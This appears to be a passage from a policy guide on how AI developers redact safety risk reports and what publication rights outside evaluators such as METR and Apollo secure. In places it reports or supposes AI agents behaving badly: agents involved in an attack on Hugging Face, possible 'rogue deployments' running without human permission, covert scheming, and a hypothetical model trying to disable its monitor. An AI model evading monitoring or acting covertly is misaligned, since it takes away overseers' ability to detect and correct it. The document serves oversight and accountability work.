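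The property claim depends partly on what xAI could reasonably have expected. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose data from pesticide makers. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could be a taking, for which Monsanto could seek compensation, if the company had submitted the data under a statutory promise of confidentiality. It found no taking for data submitted after the promise ended, because Monsanto knew by then that the agency could disclose it.

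The date xAI assembled each dataset could matter. California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, so xAI would find it harder to claim that it expected data collected after that to stay secret. It has a better argument about earlier data, although California never promised to keep that data secret.

A company can have a reasonable expectation of secrecy even without an explicit promise. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients to protect public health. Hattingh recounts that the court inferred this expectation from the long tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret.

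Hattingh worries that state AI laws could create the same kind of expectation. If SB 53 lets developers withhold trade secrets for years regardless of the risk, a later legislature that wants those facts published may face a stronger property claim. The current legislature could reduce the problem by stating that the exception is subject to public safety. It could also make disclosure voluntary and offer a benefit in return, such as protection from some lawsuits.

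The March ruling shows that a company should identify its secrets precisely. The claim "Our data is valuable" did not persuade the judge. A court could assess a more specific claim, such as that a particular cleaning method cuts training costs by 20% and that no competitor uses it. The company can ask to file such details under seal so that it can defend the secret without publishing it.

### Checking a company's redactions

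Readers cannot check a redaction from the public text alone, so someone independent has to read the full version. METR has done this for several of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes under its voluntary policy. Reviewers of legally required documents could use the same method.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) compared the public report on Claude Opus 4.6 with an unredacted copy. Anthropic had removed five passages and marked each with a footnote. METR judged the redactions on four criteria.

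| Criterion | Question | Finding for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of information did the company remove, and how much? | Five passages, mostly intellectual property |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons accurate? | Broadly yes, though METR would have described one more fully |
| Balance | Do the company's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes for all five, but Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
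| Materiality | Do the redactions affect any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions |

Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions needed only small corrections. It attributed four redactions to "intellectual property protection", but one of those covered commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. It attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR thought "public safety and operational security" would be more accurate. Such corrections are useful because a reader who distrusts commercial secrecy may still accept a security reason.

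The most important criterion for someone judging risk is materiality, meaning whether the redacted information would change their conclusion. Ten redacted pages about a company's training software may not change it, while a single redacted number could reverse it.

METR first used the criteria in October 2025, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's redactions were again fairly small, but two of them were material. One hid how much more effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in methods) Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. The other hid how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed both facts to judge how capable the models were and whether the report's conclusions applied to Opus 4.1.

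METR thought Anthropic was right to keep the details secret, but recommended that the company summarise them. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in compute, along with some details of how the two models differed. The public did not get the estimate but learned what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

A report with no redactions can also leave out important evidence. The automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no marked redactions for METR to assess. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's report said that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold in question. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the 16 had never directly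 answered.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. It relied instead on outside evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months of public use. It did not review whether Anthropic should have published the missing material.

The Opus 4.6 review had the same limit. Anthropic privately told METR that its experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out hidden tasks, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR mentioned this in its review and said it now thought the report's other experiments were slightly more likely to have undiscovered problems. The report had never included this information, so an evaluator who checks only the redactions would miss omissions like this one.

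METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing from their review. METR's evaluators had the private version and a large amount of other internal data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. They agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

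According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the report stated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Brinsa is a commentator who relies on METR's account, but if he is right, the public statement was defensible but still misleading. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

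METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, shows how much a company can remove. METR wrote the report, and the terms of access allowed Anthropic to redact it. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes passages in which METR describes submitting a full report of about 100 pages. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

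| METR's review | What Anthropic withheld | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Small passages, two of them material | Most of the argument |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Five passages, none with much influence | Most of the argument |
| February 2026 risk report, reviewed in May | Underlying evidence, without marked redactions | That the published evidence was too weak |
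| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The conclusions and some of the data |

METR's favourable verdicts on the earlier redactions therefore do not show that Anthropic's later ones were reasonable. The November assessment deserves some weight because METR saw the evidence and had criticised Anthropic's reasoning before. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main question. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different estimate.

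METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. US courts use a similar method when a federal agency refuses to release records. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), agencies have generally had to list what they are withholding and give a reason for each item, and a judge can read the records in private. But a judge can order the agency to release a record, whereas METR could not overrule Anthropic. thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would let elected officials see information withheld from the public.

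### Deciding what to remove

A company preparing a document for publication can work through these steps:

1. List the facts that the law requires the document to contain, so that nobody leaves one out and treats the omission as harmless.
2. For each sensitive passage, write down the legal ground for removing it and who could misuse or profit from it.
3. If the ground is trade secrecy, check that the fact is still secret and state what a rival could do with it. Embarrassment is not enough.
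4. Remove as little as will prevent the harm. The company may be able to hide a method but publish the result, or replace a number with a range.
5. Ask someone who has not seen the full text to read the public version and describe the risk. If their answer differs from that of someone who has read everything, put back the missing fact or summarise it.
6. Explain each redaction where it occurs, and keep the full text with a record of who approved the changes.

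A company may revise its redaction rules between reports, so it should also record which rules it applied. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to its policy since the previous report.

### One paragraph in three versions

Suppose a developer's internal risk report contains this invented paragraph:

> We trained Model K with 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations, about three times as many as Model J. Testers made 2,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and 46 (2.3%) succeeded. Our target was below 1%, and Model J's rate was 0.9%. In 38 of the 46 successes, the tester spread the request over several conversations, which our filter checks separately. We judge the remaining risk to be low because we review any account that triggers the filter twice.

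An over-redacted version might read:

> We trained Model K with (redacted) operations. Testers tried to get help with a biological weapon, and (redacted). We judge the remaining risk to be low. We redacted parts of this report to protect trade secrets and public safety.

A reader can conclude only that the company ran some kind of test and is satisfied with the result. The redactions hide that the model missed its target and that its safeguards performed worse than the previous model's. Attackers would gain little from either fact and rivals would learn nothing, so the company would struggle to show that the redactions were necessary.

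A narrowly redacted version keeps the results:

> We trained Model K with (redacted: trade secret; the figure would reveal the efficiency of our training methods) operations. Testers made 2,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and 46 (2.3%) succeeded. Our target was below 1%, and Model J's rate was 0.9%. In 38 of the 46 successes, the tester used (redacted: public safety; attackers could copy the method). We judge the remaining risk low because we review any account that triggers the filter twice.

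The reader now knows that the company missed its target by a wide margin. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.7% to 3.1%, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the miss. The reader can also ask why the company released the model anyway.

But this version still hides a flaw in the company's reasoning. A tester who splits a request across conversations may never trigger the filter, and then the account reviews would not catch them. Readers who don't know the method can't see that the company's reason for calling the risk low may not apply to most of the successful attacks. Under METR's criteria, this redaction is justified but material.

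The company could instead replace the sensitive details with ranges and a summary:

> We trained Model K with two to five times as many operations as Model J. Between 2% and 3% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeeded. This was above our target of less than 1% and more than double Model J's rate. Most of the successes used one method, which our account reviews may also miss. We still judge the remaining risk to be low.

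This discloses the increase in compute and the weakness in the account reviews without revealing the exact figure or the method. But without the number of attempts, the reader cannot calculate how uncertain the failure rate is. A range of "between 0% and 5%" would also be true, but it would hide that the company had missed its target.

The best public version would include the exact test results from the narrowly redacted paragraph, along with the compute range and the warning about account reviews. If even the warning would help attackers, the company could share it only with the regulator or an outside evaluator until it fixes the filter, and state when it will publish the rest.

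## Securing outside evaluators' right to publish

An outside evaluator can often read what a company removes from its public documents, but can disclose it only if the contract allows. For example, an evaluator who had read the full report on Model K could have warned the public that the account reviews might miss most of the successful attacks, if the contract allowed it.

A publication right lets an evaluator publish its findings without the company's approval of the conclusions. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators something close to this. The agreements that followed vary widely, even between evaluators working for the same company.

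### The terms to check

| Term | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, dates and questions the evaluator may examine |
| Access | Whether evaluators can search for evidence themselves or must ask for it |
| Approval | Whether the company approves the whole text or only the non-public facts in it |
| Grounds for redaction | A short list of categories, or anything the company calls confidential |
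| Disclosure of redactions | Whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing and how much it matters |
| Staff interviews | Who chooses the staff, and whether the evaluator can publish what they say |
| Timing | How long the company can spend on a draft, and whether the report must wait for the model's release |
| Exit | Whether the evaluator can leave and explain why |

A weak term in an evaluator's agreement can cancel a strong one. An evaluator with complete control over its text still cannot report on models or questions that the agreement excludes, so the company can limit what is published without redacting anything.

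Letting evaluators disclose redactions harms a company least, because readers learn that a number is missing but not what it is. Refusing to allow even this is harder to defend than keeping the number secret.

### When the company approved everything

Until recently, evaluators commonly worked under non-disclosure agreements. In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from several of its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. One contract required evaluators to submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI said it checked reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check gives a company more power than it seems to, because a company that dislikes a finding will usually say it is wrong.

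The extracts also defined confidential information broadly. The definition covered the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract, so an evaluator could not freely tell readers what restrictions it had accepted. It also covered the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date, so OpenAI could delay a report by delaying the model's release. If OpenAI never released a model because it was dangerous, the evidence of danger would stay confidential too. Another extract let confidentiality lapse after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model.

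OpenAI points out that METR, Apollo Research and others published reports under such terms. Apollo specialises in scheming, where an AI model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The published reports show that OpenAI did not veto everything, but readers can't know what the evaluators would have written if OpenAI had no veto.

The questionnaire for AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) described less restrictive options. It distinguished evaluators who could publish after a model's release without approval from those who first had to go through company review. Under a third option, the company commits in advance to reprinting an independent report, unredacted, in the document it publishes with the model.

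### Clearing the facts but not the report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, separated approval of facts from approval of the text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the unedited text in which a model reasons), and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

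METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made only minor edits in response. The companies could therefore keep evidence out of the public report but could not veto its conclusions. METR was free to conclude that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

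METR made two large concessions in return. It disclosed redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. It also let each company leave silently at any time before approving the use of its information.

When a company can quietly withdraw from an assessment, the published results can make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose five companies join and one withdraws after receiving a damning private report. The public report covers only the other four, and readers can't tell that the worst result is missing. The evaluator could prevent this by naming the participants at the start.

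An evaluator that does not reach a verdict needs to say very little. The list of assessments in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes an entry for Claude Opus 4.6 that reads, "We declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6." This reveals nothing confidential, but it stops readers from assuming that Apollo examined the model and found it safe.

### Two assessments at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

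OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, into its offices twice that summer under different publication terms.

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

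OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. If the summary doesn't mention a particular weakness, readers therefore can't tell whether the evaluators didn't find it or OpenAI removed it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

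Security was a good reason to keep the details of each weakness secret, but not to hide whether OpenAI had removed anything.

The other assessment concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain the terms of their work in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

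The investigation's scope excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and whether its planned fixes would work. Someone deciding whether OpenAI had followed its safety policy would want answers to most of these questions. Even a candid report could not clear OpenAI on them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but three terms limited the damage:

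- The evaluators could describe the general scope and terms of their work.
- They and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction.
- A statement on the first page tells readers whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text does not mention. The evaluators wrote that it had not.

The evaluators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The evaluators paraphrased some of the others and put each paraphrase in curly brackets, which lets readers distinguish it from an agent's own words. A numerical cap is a strange way to protect secrets, because it doesn't depend on how sensitive each passage is. But OpenAI may have worried that rivals could use a large sample to learn how its models reason.

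The evaluators' freedom to describe the limitations of their data also seems to have improved the evidence. On their first visit, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in drafts that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. If the contract had stopped the evaluators from mentioning gaps, OpenAI would have had less reason to fill them.

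OpenAI's feedback also led the evaluators to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their conclusions, but emphasis affects what readers remember. An evaluator could address this by publishing a list of the substantive changes it made at the company's suggestion.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted evaluators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, and thought Congress might have to require this after serious incidents.

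### The September pledges and the October talks

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, the company added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

In October Reuters reported that the two companies were asking for much more control in private. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind the companies already used, which could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent.

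The sources were anonymous, and both companies objected to the description, but their replies partly support it. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports until they had established a working relationship. Amodei's pledge contained no such exception, at least in the words Reuters quotes.

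OpenAI replied that it did not ask to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. That practice matches the Hugging Face investigation, but not the monitoring assessment OpenAI had run at almost the same time.

Anthropic's exception could apply to Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic announced in September that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator, but the two had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it could require approval of Faculty's early reports. Readers of those reports should check whether Faculty states who had final approval.

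### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

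METR may also describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. An important difference is that a bank cannot decline to have examiners.

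METR, the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, though they see less. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Three weeks later, METR published its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed. The redactions do not show that Anthropic broke its October promise, since ETV Bharat reports McCandlish as saying that the work began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR was still able to say that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

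METR's next report under the October terms will be a better test. Evidence about what is speeding up research is not customer data, and only some of it would concern model architecture. If Anthropic removes the same kind of evidence again, either its list of permitted redactions is longer than the public descriptions suggest or it interprets the list broadly.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the announcement at length.

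| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Staff, models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | One training run; a broader assessment of monitoring depends on further agreement |
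| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire but not METR or Transluce, though those two may accept free computing or model credits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's, but it will publish some of what it learns.

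None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. thezvi considers this check the main job of an embedded evaluator. The closest to it is a second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

OpenAI's announcement presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi notes that the announcement does not mention Altman's more demanding pledge. The Accord is easier to satisfy because, as Reuters observes, it lists independent evaluation among its measures without saying how to carry it out.

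### Apollo's terms and the use of attestation

Apollo Research has described its terms most fully. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

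OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, since almost any embarrassing record from inside an AI company also contains something confidential. But Apollo can list the questions it could not answer, so OpenAI cannot block a whole line of inquiry without readers finding out.

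Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

A company can reasonably ask for attestation, because an engineer may be mistaken or know about only one of several monitoring systems, and the company should be able to correct errors before publication. But OpenAI also chooses whom Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. If an employee outside the approved group contacts the evaluators, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management would therefore have to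 let management know that they wanted to talk.

A contract could keep the benefit of attestation and reduce this problem by giving the company ten working days to confirm or correct a statement. If the company did neither, the evaluator could publish the statement as unconfirmed and without the employee's name. Evaluators should also be able to hear from any employee in confidence, even if they then need other evidence to publish.

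### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who controls the text | What the company can remove | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract extracts, 2025 | OpenAI, by written approval | Anything confidential, including results from unreleased models | Only with approval |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | METR | Its own non-public information | Yes; METR noted only highly relevant ones |
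| OpenAI monitoring assessment, summer 2026 | The evaluators, but limited to a broad summary | Sensitive information | No |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | The evaluators | Any non-public information | Yes, usually in agreed wording |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | METR | Limited categories | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
| Anthropic and SecureBio, 2026 | Anthropic, by permission | Anything, by refusing permission | Depends on permission |
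| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Apollo | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, with their effect on the conclusions |

A hypothetical case illustrates these differences. An evaluator reads a company's monitoring logs for June and finds that a model tried to disable its monitor 12 times. An engineer then mentions over lunch that the monitor was off for nine days in June. The company considers both facts confidential.

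Under the 2025 extracts, the evaluator could not publish either fact without written approval. Under the terms of the summer monitoring assessment, it could publish a general statement that the model had sometimes tried to evade oversight, but readers would not know if the company removed even that statement. METR's terms at Anthropic would let it publish both facts unless one fell into a listed category.

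Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator could report that the model had tried to disable its monitor, though the company might redact the number. The evaluator could report the nine-day gap only if the company confirmed it or the evaluator found other proof. It should therefore check the logs for a nine-day stretch without records, which would mean it no longer needed the engineer's remark. But it could not do this if the agreed assessment period began on 1 July.

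Twelve attempts in 21 monitored days suggest about 17 over the whole month, or more if the model behaved worse when it was not monitored. An evaluator who could not mention the gap in monitoring would mislead readers, even though the count of twelve was accurate.

### The worry about leaks

The companies fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. An embedded evaluator may learn as much as an employee about which research is working, and the evaluator's organisation may assess a competitor a month later. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their own staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

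Evaluators do take precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that METR keeps from most of its own staff. But METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a company could reasonably ask for strong security before sharing its most valuable research.

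These are good arguments for supervised access, company laptops and a waiting period before an evaluator moves to a rival. They are weaker for controlling reports, because an evaluator who wanted to help a rival would not do it in a document that the company reads first. A ban on simultaneous work for rivals should apply to individuals, not whole organisations. METR had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI by November, and there are too few experienced evaluators for each company to have its own.

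A report can still reveal a secret by accident, so some review is necessary. Some facts, such as training compute, are useful both to rivals and to people judging risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A contract can prevent some of those arguments by listing facts the evaluator may always publish, at least as a range.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

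Critics of OpenAI's November agreements have focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an evaluator's team and sets different terms for each evaluator. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and said nobody had a good answer.

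OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. According to Infobae, the safety committee of OpenAI's board will also receive the full reports and can talk to the evaluators directly. This gives the committee, which sits above the company's management, a chance to notice an unjustified redaction, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and is not an outside check.

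The critics are right about access, because an employee who could talk only to selected colleagues, about selected models, for a few months would not have ordinary employee access. OpenAI has come closer to its promise on publication. Apollo's terms are clearly better than those of the summer's monitoring assessment and the 2025 contracts, because Apollo controls its conclusions and can show readers where evidence is missing. Transluce's terms are worse, since it cannot publish any results about internal models. Nathan Calvin of Encode called METR's assignment extremely narrow but still thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step, according to thezvi.

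On paper, Anthropic kept its promise to METR, but not for every evaluator, because those in its lowest tier still need permission to publish. That may be acceptable for a short technical check by an organisation that sees little, as long as nobody cites the check as independent confirmation that Anthropic is safe.

### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Even with a good contract, an evaluator still faces some pressure. Frontier companies decide who sees their unreleased models, so an evaluator that offends one may lose the access its work depends on. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

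METR writes in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise and later decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

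An evaluator should usually leave out claims it cannot defend. But METR applied this caution to claims that would embarrass a company, and does not mention applying it to flattering ones. If an evaluator drops doubtful criticism but keeps doubtful praise, its report will be too favourable even if every sentence is true.

Wijk and colleagues had a more public-spirited reason for restraint. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and they say this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted theirs. Their worry is sensible as long as companies can choose whether to invite investigators. A legal duty to admit them would largely remove that worry, because a company could no longer respond to criticism by keeping them out.

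Money matters less for METR, which relies on donations and does not accept payment for its assessments. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free use of companies' models, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days at OpenAI. METR could probably pay for this use itself, but donations cannot buy it access to an unreleased model.

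METR has criticised the evidence in Anthropic's reports more than once, despite its dependence on the company. But readers cannot tell from the published criticism how much METR left out. An evaluator could be blunter under a fixed-term contract that the company could not end over an unfavourable finding. Such a contract would help most early in the term, before the evaluator began to worry about renewal.

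### Common standards and independent assignment

In September a group of evaluators published a letter on the minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to companies, and protection from retaliation. If enough evaluators refused to work without these conditions, a company could not avoid them by choosing a less demanding evaluator.

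OpenAI has proposed its own principles. Under them, companies and evaluators would agree on scope and access before testing. Evaluators would disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, and companies could protect sensitive information. OpenAI's principles overlap with the letter's on control of findings. They differ most on access, because the letter calls for broad access and OpenAI would leave it to negotiation.

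Apollo Research makes a technical case for giving outside evaluators broad access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development and that tests of the finished model could not have caught it. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can have little to report, even with a full right to publish.

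The law does not yet settle these matters. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but does not give those evaluators a right to publish. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let companies pay their own evaluators, the arrangement Bullock warned about.

Alternatively, someone other than the company could choose the evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories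 then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. A chimney reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive. And because only a handful of evaluators are qualified, a random draw would often pick the same ones. Still, evaluators would have less incentive to please a particular company if a central fund paid them and an independent body assigned them. That body would need legal power to secure access, or companies could refuse the evaluators it sent.

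A public body could do the evaluations itself, but it may also withhold its findings. In October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Chowdhury's organisation helped run a two-day exercise in which teams of researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (Will Knight, Wired, 2025) reported that NIST finished a report on the exercise but never published it. People familiar with the matter told Knight that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

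NIST had no trade secrets of its own to protect and did not depend on a company's invitation, but political pressure apparently still kept it from publishing. A law that creates a public evaluator should therefore require it to publish at least a summary by a fixed date, and should let outside participants publish their own results if the evaluator misses that date.

### A clause for the contract

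Until a law sets common terms, evaluators have to negotiate their own. This clause covers the most important ones:

> The evaluator decides the conclusions and wording of its report. Within ten working days of receiving a draft, the company may remove customer data, legally privileged material, and technical details that would help someone copy its methods or defeat its safeguards. The company may not remove anything for being unfavourable. The evaluator may mark each removal, say what type of material was removed, and explain how the removal affects the conclusions. If the assessment ends early, the evaluator may say so and give its reasons without revealing confidential information. These rights apply whether or not the company releases the model.

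The deadline stops a company from delaying a report by never finishing its review. The last sentence stops it from suppressing a finding by keeping the model internal. The company may still argue that an embarrassing fact is a technical detail, so the contract should name a third party, acceptable to both sides, to read the disputed passage in confidence and decide within a few days.

An evaluator with little bargaining power may have to accept weaker publication rights. It should give up the right to publish exact figures before it gives up the right to mark redactions or to announce that it has left. Readers can allow for a missing number if they know it is missing. If a company refuses both rights, the evaluator can still do useful private work for it, but neither the company nor the evaluator should describe the result as an independent assessment.

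## Withholding findings because of legal exposure

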